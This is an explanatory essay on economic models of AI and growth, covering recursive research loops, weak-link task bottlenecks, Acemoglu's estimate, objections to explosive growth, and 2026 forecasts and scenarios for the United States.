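Some research has to happen in sequence. A laboratory cannot design its next experiment until it knows the result of the last one, and hiring more researchers does not make a drug trial finish sooner. If such delays are the main limit, growth approaches a ceiling as research effort increases, and automation can only bring it closer. This would explain why technology has grown at a fairly constant rate for more than a century although the number of researchers has greatly increased. AI might raise the ceiling by making each step faster, but Trammell and Korinek consider the size of that effect speculative.

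Researchers may also need information that only real economic activity produces. AI models learned a great deal from text that people had put on the internet, but much of what workers know comes from doing their jobs, and nobody has written it down. If further progress depends on this knowledge, research could again expand only as fast as production with human workers, however many virtual researchers the chips can run.

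Speeding up research can also make it less profitable. A firm that invents a better process earns extra profit until a competitor improves on it. If improvements arrived ever faster, this period of profit would shrink towards zero and firms would stop investing. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Aghion and two co-authors in which each innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one. In that model, the shorter period of profit discourages investment so much that growth falls. This limit depends on private profit, so it would be weaker for government-funded research.

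### How quickly the loop can turn

The equations for the software loop treat improvement as continuous, so a slightly better AI system immediately speeds up research. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before they can use it. Toby Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the loop once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, August 2026) shows that a capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough.

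If each generation takes half as long as the last, starting at one year, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain from each would make capability infinite by then. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the hundredth arrives after about 5 years and the millionth after about 14. Only finitely many generations arrive by any given date, so capability is still finite at that date, even if the gain from each is enormous.

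Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developers can improve the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He therefore thinks it plausible that AI progress would speed up as machines took over more of the research, settle at a faster exponential rate once generation times could fall no further, and eventually level off.

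Economic growth could still become explosive even if AI capability stays finite. Ord notes that AI progress only ten times as fast as before would bring a decade's worth of advances each year.

He also points out that many of these models describe the efficiency of AI systems rather than their intelligence. More efficient software could supply unlimited numbers of virtual researchers that still perform poorly at tasks where success is hard to check. These researchers could transform some fields but contribute little to others.

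### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) estimate whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to sustain acceleration without more human researchers or computing power. They multiply three effects, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result exceeds 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

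They use a value of 1 for the first effect because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, so for the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

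The paper compares this threshold with a rough estimate of what AI has contributed so far. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over the 16 points gained since February 2025 amounts to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required roughly a tenfold increase, so the paper concludes that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining.

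The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%, below the estimated contribution of AI. But staff productivity overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs computing power for experiments. An older estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training AI models. If human work has the same weight in research, a fourfold increase in staff productivity raises total research effort by only about 59%.

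| Assumption | Gain needed per index point | Estimated gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Human work counts for a third of research | 15% | 3% |

The reported fourfold increase is doubtful. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Discoveries do not necessarily increase in proportion to code, because some of the code may have little value or may have to wait for experiments to finish.

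Other company figures suggest that AI is doing more of the research, although they do not measure how much it speeds up progress. When Anthropic compared people's choices during AI research with Claude's, the model's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests AI has become much more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it also means research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. If improvement in algorithms has not sped up to match, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

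Cunningham and colleagues expect each index point to become more valuable as AI improves, so the loop could cross the threshold soon. An average since early 2025 may understate its current strength. Better data would help, particularly on how much laboratories spend running AI for research, but Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the loop could later strengthen or run into a limit.

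Even self-sustaining AI progress might have a limited effect on economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI systems learn more easily from tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as making a program run faster. They may therefore become much better at improving their own code while remaining less useful for work whose results take a long time to judge or are hard to judge. Narrow progress could still lead to broad capabilities, for instance if an AI system optimising algorithms discovered a way to learn new jobs from far fewer examples.

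## Growth when some tasks still need people

If machines take over only part of the work, the rest can hold back the whole economy. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs nurses to lift and wash patients. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, output requires many tasks, and machines do the automated ones while people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so a lot of one task cannot make up for too little of another. Economists call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

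### How the slowest tasks limit output

With an elasticity of exactly 0.5, the model reduces to a simple rule:

output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ amount done of each task)

The average speed of a journey follows the same rule. Suppose a traveller covers half the distance by road and half by rail, both at 50 kilometres an hour. If the rail half became instantaneous, the journey would take half as long and the average speed would be 100 kilometres an hour, which is the most that faster trains alone could achieve.

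In the same way, making half of all tasks free doubles output if the workers who did the other half stay where they are and nobody joins them. If the displaced workers move to those tasks and do them equally well, each remaining task has twice as many workers. That doubles output again, to four times its original level. In general, if people still do a share f of the tasks and the elasticity is σ (sigma), output rises by a factor of

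(1 ÷ f)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) if workers stay where they are

(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) if they move

Machines can bring most of this gain without being infinitely productive. If they increase the output of the automated half tenfold and no workers move, total output rises by 82%. The automated half also becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it and limit overall growth.

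Computers are a recent example. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

### Steady automation and steady growth

Aghion and his co-authors asked what happens if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Suppose the fraction is 1% and the number of workers is constant. Fewer tasks then depend on people, and each of those tasks has more workers. Once equipment is plentiful, the two effects together give

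growth of output = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ) = 1% ÷ 0.5 = 2%

After 69 years, people do half of the tasks and output has quadrupled, as in the earlier example. After 200 years they do 13% of them, and after 500 years less than 1%, but growth is still 2% a year.

Labour also keeps its share of income. With the island's saving rate of 21% and depreciation of 5%, equipment settles at three times annual output and earns a third of income. Workers do an ever smaller part of the work, but because that part is scarce, they still receive the other two thirds. The model therefore reproduces both of Kaldor's regularities, which makes it the best account of how AI could sustain growth without changing its rate. In this account, AI continues the automation of tasks that came earlier from steam, electricity and computers. If no more tasks were automated and nothing else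 improved, growth would stop.

The same reasoning applies to research. If returns to research are one third and the number of researchers stays constant, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year would keep technology growing by about 0.67% a year. Partial automation could therefore sustain growth in semi-endogenous models without the population growth they otherwise require.

The pace of automation in the model could rise above 1%, however. If AI raised it to 4%, growth would rise to 8% and capital's share of income to 62%. If automation went faster than 8%, saving could no longer fund enough machines for the newly automated tasks, and growth would level off at 16%.

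The model also assumes that machines never get better at tasks they already do. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since farmers went from the plough to the tractor and then to satellite-guided machinery. If machines do improve, either growth or capital's share generally rises over time. Alternating periods of fast automation and no automation can produce results that resemble recent American data, but the model has enough adjustable numbers to produce many other patterns.

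### What automation has contributed since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how much of American growth came from automation. In their model, both machines and people can improve at each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. The productivity gain comes after the switch, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the machine and the worker cost the same.

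No official statistics record which tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated them. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

The calculation assumes an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. Under the formula for steady automation, this means automation raised labour productivity by 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or 2.4% a year. Official data imply labour productivity growth of about 2.3% a year, so people getting better at their own tasks would have added almost nothing. Machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

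Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, so that machines kept doing the same third of the tasks. The economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain.

This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth would largely disappear. The figures are also preliminary. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, February 2026) put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

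### How much AI could add if weak links remain

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all of software's current work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If AI instead took over half of all work, measured by pay, including everything a person can do remotely on a computer, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

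That figure applies if displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the same model would give a rise of about 48%. Many office workers would be poor substitutes for nurses or electricians, at least at first, so the short-run gain probably lies between the two figures.

In another model, automation also speeds up research, which makes more automation possible. Jones and Tonetti ran it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation is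 an extreme case because it starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate.

Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, argues that even this scenario is too slow. The essay gives 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario, apparently from a later version of the figures. Bayesian Investor instead predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks.

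A simulation fitted to past data can't establish when AI will be able to do particular jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, machines take decades to become cheaper than people at the remaining tasks because they improve at the historical pace. If general-purpose AI made it possible to automate many of those tasks at once, output could rise much faster, even with the same elasticity.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing forward its dangers. Growth accelerates only if machines take over nearly all the tasks that hold production back, but someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

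### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a much smaller figure by counting only the savings AI would bring within ten years. He uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that when part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by that part's share of the economy multiplied by its cost saving.

He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. Using AI would be profitable within the decade for about 23% of these, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI assistants suggested a saving of about 27% on labour, and labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks:

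0.20 × 0.23 × 0.54 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0067

Total factor productivity would therefore rise by about 0.7% over the whole decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Because the formula multiplies four fractions, moderate changes to them compound. If AI were profitable for all the affected tasks and saved 50% of labour, the gain would be 5.4%, eight times Acemoglu's estimate. Jones and Tonetti cite Aghion and Bunel, who question some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrive at 0.7 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which uses the same framework with different inputs, based on data about how people use Anthropic's AI models.

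Later progress has cast more doubt on some of the inputs than on others. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported productivity gains equivalent to saving 29% to 50% of their time. These are their own estimates, and AI suits their occupation unusually well, but the whole range is above 27%. The share of tasks for which AI is profitable came from a study of computer vision, and AI has since become cheaper and more general.

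Acemoglu said in Fortune (2024) that he had ruled out work that involves a lot of physical interaction, such as construction, and work with a central social element, including much of academia. Excluding physical work has proved more accurate than excluding research, since AI companies now use their models extensively to develop new ones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that research is one of the most important channels he omits, and that even a moderate shift towards research with more computing power could double productivity growth.

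Acemoglu has not changed his view much. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks huge productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking). He doubts it is near, because current models do too many parts of real jobs badly. His small estimate is therefore for a decade without such AI and does not contradict models that assume it.

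### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can do most or all human work and ask what could still prevent explosive growth. They rate how likely each of nine objections is to succeed. Several of the objections are that people will still do some tasks, so their strength depends on the formula for the gain when displaced workers move to those tasks. The table shows how many times output would multiply if machines did everything else at almost no cost.

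| Share of tasks people still do | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 5% | 72 | 400 | 21,700 |

The gains are large even in the left-hand column, but output stops growing once machines have made all the other tasks free. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A hundredfold rise means average growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, 26% if it takes twenty, and 12% if it takes forty.

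Erdil and Besiroglu consider elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti argue that this kind of evidence overstates the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to higher wages by giving more tasks to machines. If they are right, the left-hand column is closer to the truth. The table is also too optimistic if machines remain scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

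#### Regulation

Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, or require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals. Such a rule would limit output in the same way as a task that machines cannot do. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the economic and military value of AI would give governments strong reasons to permit it, and that cheaper training would make restrictions harder to enforce. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers evaded the bans and industrial technology spread anyway.

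They judge regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Their example mainly concerns restricting the spread of a technology across borders. A country may find it easier to enforce a rule that only licensed people can perform surgery or approve a building, and the professions that benefit would have a reason to defend it.

#### Slow automation and adoption

AI might automate easy office tasks decades before it can do difficult physical work, which would spread the resulting growth over a longer period. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if it took 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that more computing power and better algorithms would probably take AI from being economically useful to automating all work within 30 to 40 years.

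They also point out that the last tasks matter most. In the model of steady growth, firms automate 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year. If they instead automated 1% of the *original* tasks each year, people would have no tasks left after a century. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plentiful machines, output would grow by 2% in the first year, by 23% in the year when people's share of tasks falls from 10% to 9%, and by 56% in the year when it falls from 5% to 4%. Several decades of slow growth would therefore not rule out explosive growth at the end.

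For these reasons they judge slow automation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though they find this objection more compelling than most. Their reply mainly concerns what AI can do, but firms may take much longer to use it. A company that buys AI systems may first have to reorganise its work and retrain its staff, so productivity stays flat or falls before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. In Fortune (2026), the economist Torsten Slok accepts that AI may be following a J-curve but says the evidence does not yet show it. Such delays could spread the gains over enough years to keep growth below 30%, unless firms built around AI from the start replaced slower competitors.

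#### Physical bottlenecks

Land and energy probably leave room for a large increase in output, so Erdil and Besiroglu focus on how quickly people and machines can build equipment. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require only twice that 15% rate, and AI could help build the equipment.

They use history to estimate, roughly, a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth has accelerated tenfold. The estimate rests on one earlier case, the slowing of population growth, so it is hardly more than a guess. They think the true probability is substantially lower and that physical bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. China, however, was partly copying technology and equipment already developed elsewhere, whereas an economy at the frontier would also have to design what it built.

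#### A preference for human work

Customers may keep paying for human work in fields such as therapy and teaching. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that such preferences protect 5% to 10% of current tasks from automation, and they consider an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 realistic for consumers. Output could then rise more than a thousandfold, so they think these preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

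They find that output would rise eightfold even if people insisted on human work for 25% of tasks and the elasticity were one third. They say this growth would be explosive if it took less than a decade, but to meet their threshold of 30% a year on average, it would have to happen within eight years. Their result also depends on enough displaced workers becoming therapists, teachers or performers whom customers want.

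#### The combined verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that harder research, physical limits or the precedent of earlier technologies would prevent explosive growth. They consider it unlikely that errors in measuring GDP, or difficulties in getting AI systems to do what people want, would prevent it. Even if each of the nine obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can still be substantial. That chance is smaller than it would be if the obstacles were independent, because they tend to occur together. For example, a low elasticity would strengthen several of them at once. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

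### Which tasks stay closed to machines, and for how long

The two sides disagree more about the last few per cent of tasks than about the models. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth becomes explosive if machines can eventually do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth rises for a time and then falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year if machines improve as they have across private business.

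In that slower scenario, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so past growth gives little information about which path the economy is on. Evidence about particular tasks is more useful. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep for decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. Better robots could take over the rewiring but not human sport, because the audience is paying to watch people.

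A task that machines cannot do limits total output only if the rest of the economy depends on it. Builders need working electrical systems, but a factory can expand without professional football. If football remained a human job, its share of spending might rise as other goods became cheaper. Measured growth could then slow even while the production of energy, chips and machines continued to accelerate.

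An essential task that machines can't do would limit growth only if it stayed beyond them for long enough. In the example where output rises a hundredfold and people keep 10% of tasks, growth would average more than 30% a year if machines took over the other 90% within 17 years. If the change took much longer, average growth would be below 30%, unless machines learned to do the remaining tasks in the meantime.

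## What forecasts and current data show

Recent forecasts for the United States range from growth close to today's rate to 15% a year by 2030. Forecasters differ on what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, and how quickly investors will pay for the equipment it needs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts such assumptions into a single model so that readers can compare their consequences. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The Institute's parent company develops and sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though the paper describes its views as the authors' own.

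### Three scenarios for 2030

The model divides work into single instances of a task, such as reviewing one contract. AI can help a worker do the task faster (augmentation), or it can do the task alone, in which case the income goes to the owners of the equipment. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks that still need people can hold output back.

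All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models suggest that AI can affect 14% of tasks, weighted by pay. The starting assumption is that people use it for a tenth of those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. The scenarios then diverge, and the table compares their results for 2030 with an economy that has no AI and grows by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
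|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Output above the no-AI path** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **Growth in the year to 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
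| Capital above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The productivity figures follow roughly from multiplying the inputs, as in Acemoglu's estimate. In the substantial scenario, labour earns 60% of income, AI can affect 30% of its tasks, people use AI for 40% of those, and each gain is 0.45 in logarithms (the 57% in the table):

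0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

This is about 3%, but output rises by 8.3%. Most of the difference comes from more capital, because each automated task needs equipment to do what a worker did before.

Investors would have to spend about half of GDP each year for three and a half years on that equipment, on top of their ordinary investment. In the model, capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so a stock 56% larger means extra equipment worth almost two years of output. Even the substantial scenario requires about 14% of GDP a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but they argue that investors around the world would finance AI equipment and that builders could install it within a year or two. If capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the extreme scenario would raise output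 by 21% instead of 32%, and average wages would be 9% below the no-AI path instead of 10% above it.

In the extreme scenario as published, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and 18% of these workers are unemployed. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher because physical and personal work has become the scarce input.

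AI contributes little to growth through research. In the extreme scenario, it raises the growth of the stock of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, which leaves the stock only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so it raises the research budget only by raising output. The model also uses returns to research of about 0.35, and the benefits take decades to build up.

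They consider this effect a likely lower bound, because new ideas in their model never improve AI itself. Any such feedback has to be included in the assumed gains per task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to the public, says the extreme one would probably require AI that improves itself. The 15% growth rate therefore does not test whether the research loop is strong enough to produce such growth, because the progress the loop would have to deliver is an assumption of the scenario.

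The scenarios have no probabilities attached. They leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. They also leave out catastrophic risks, financial disruption and the possibility that unemployed workers spend less and so put others out of work. Anthropic reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

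Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. They ran the answers through the model, and the median result was output 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents did not forecast growth, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about capital as well as on their answers.

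### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for growth forecasts directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

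- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory.

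A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave a probability of 39% to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth, first assuming nothing about AI progress and then assuming the rapid scenario.

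| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Medians for the moderate scenario lie between the overall and rapid figures. Even AI experts' median for the rapid scenario is less than a fifth of the 30% that would count as explosive growth. These forecasts are highly uncertain, however. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, economists' typical 80% range runs from 1% to 7%, and AI experts' from 2.3% to 9.3%.

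The economists' forecast is hard to reconcile with the growth models. Annual growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines could produce that gain by making a fifth of tasks free, even if the workers they displaced stayed idle. In the rapid scenario, AI could do most tasks by 2030. A machine that costs as much as the worker it replaces saves nothing at first, but the forecast still implies that AI gets cheaper very slowly, that firms leave most of its abilities unused, or that other problems cancel much of the gain.

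Economists pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres take years to build. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to slow growth. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh such obstacles.

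Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. If so, better AI models alone will not settle the dispute, because economists can accept that AI is highly capable and still expect slow growth.

The sample makes the medians less reliable. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known, which included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot correct for other differences between people who spent about eight hours answering and people who did not. The survey also closed in February 2026, before several of this year's leading models came out.

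### AI as a tool or as a workforce

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, extends the horizon to 2045 and compares two extremes. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers completely, and owners can create more of them by buying computing equipment. The production functions are

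Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (T × people)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (T × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

where T is technology and ω (omega) is the number of workers that one agent can replace. The number of agents depends mainly on the stock of computing equipment, but they multiply faster once computing becomes cheap enough. Agents can also work as researchers and so raise T.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The number of workers one agent could replace ranged from 1 to 10, and the number of agents a given amount of computing could support varied a thousandfold. The number of agents supported affected the results most, followed by the share of GDP invested in computing.

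| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few extreme simulations raise this average greatly. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after twenty years, which better describes a typical simulation. Agent World grows faster in 98% of the simulations, but mainly because Sytsma defines Tool World as an economy limited by its human population.

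Research matters much more here than in the Anthropic scenarios. Sytsma's research equation, as printed, implies returns of about 1.8, roughly five times the value that Korinek and colleagues use. His explanation of the equation suggests that one exponent should have a minus sign, which would still give returns of about 0.7. Agents also add directly to the number of researchers. When they make up more than 90% of the research workforce, growth by 2045 is at least 15 percentage points faster than in Tool World, whereas a share of 10% to 50% makes little difference. In most of these simulations, the largest gains would come late.

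Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with models of this more ambitious kind, including GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025. GATE combines a model of how computing power and software improve AI with a model of automation and economic growth. In GATE, investment responds to the returns from automation, so expected gains can attract the investment needed for further automation. Sytsma's simulations instead use fixed shares of output for investment in ordinary capital and in computing. GATE is therefore better suited to studying the feedback between AI and investment, but its results depend on how much computing power is needed to automate each task, which nobody has measured for most jobs.

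### What output and productivity show so far

Current data show none of these accelerations. World output grew at an ordinary rate in 2025. American output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues, including the recovery from the pandemic. Total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year, half its rate in the decades after the Second World War.

Productivity is a better measure of AI's contribution than GDP, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for them. If American companies increased their spending on data centres from zero to 1% of GDP, and half of it went on imported chips, the spending would add at most 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, because GDP subtracts imports. Spending the same share the next year would add almost nothing to growth, which depends on the increase in spending.

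The finished data centres also add to output by running software for customers. If they have to earn about 20% of their cost each year to cover wear and a normal profit, they add about 0.2% to GDP. Growth accounting counts this as a contribution from capital, so total factor productivity rises only if customers gain more from the computing than they pay for it, for example if a law firm can handle more cases with the same lawyers and equipment.

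Even if AI is already raising productivity, the effect would be hard to see. Mid-2026 estimates by Korinek and colleagues imply that AI has raised total factor productivity by 0.2% to 0.3% since 2024, or little more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Ordinary variation could easily hide a change of that size. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but many used it for only a few tasks.

### Nordhaus's tests for an acceleration

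In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether economic data already showed signs of a coming singularity. If computers can replace other inputs easily enough, with an elasticity of substitution above one, then as computers get cheaper, both their share of income and capital's overall share should rise, and growth should speed up. Sytsma reports that Nordhaus did not consider a singularity imminent under his main assumptions, although it remained possible in the longer term.

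Data to 2025 give a similar picture:

- **Growth rates.** Neither output nor productivity has accelerated.
- **Capital's share.** It has risen in the United States, but slowly. Labour's share fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. At that pace, capital's share would take roughly a century to rise from 40% to 50%.
- **Substitution.** Computers have become vastly cheaper, yet their share of income in American business has fallen since 2000. That is what one would expect if the elasticity were below one.

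The rise in capital's share is weak evidence that an acceleration is coming, because it began long before modern AI and could have other causes. The evidence on substitution is stronger, but it comes from computers that mostly helped people work. The elasticity of substitution could be much higher for machines that can take over whole jobs, and past data would not show this. In Hanson's model, for example, wages keep rising until machines start to replace workers. The tests can therefore show that an acceleration has not begun, but they are of little use for predicting whether one will start within a few years.

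### How much warning the data could give

The Anthropic scenarios can be used to estimate when different futures would start to become distinguishable in the data. The table applies the paper's formulas to the start of 2028.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Work done with AI, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Work done with AI, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
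| Added productivity growth a year, mid-2026 to start of 2028 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

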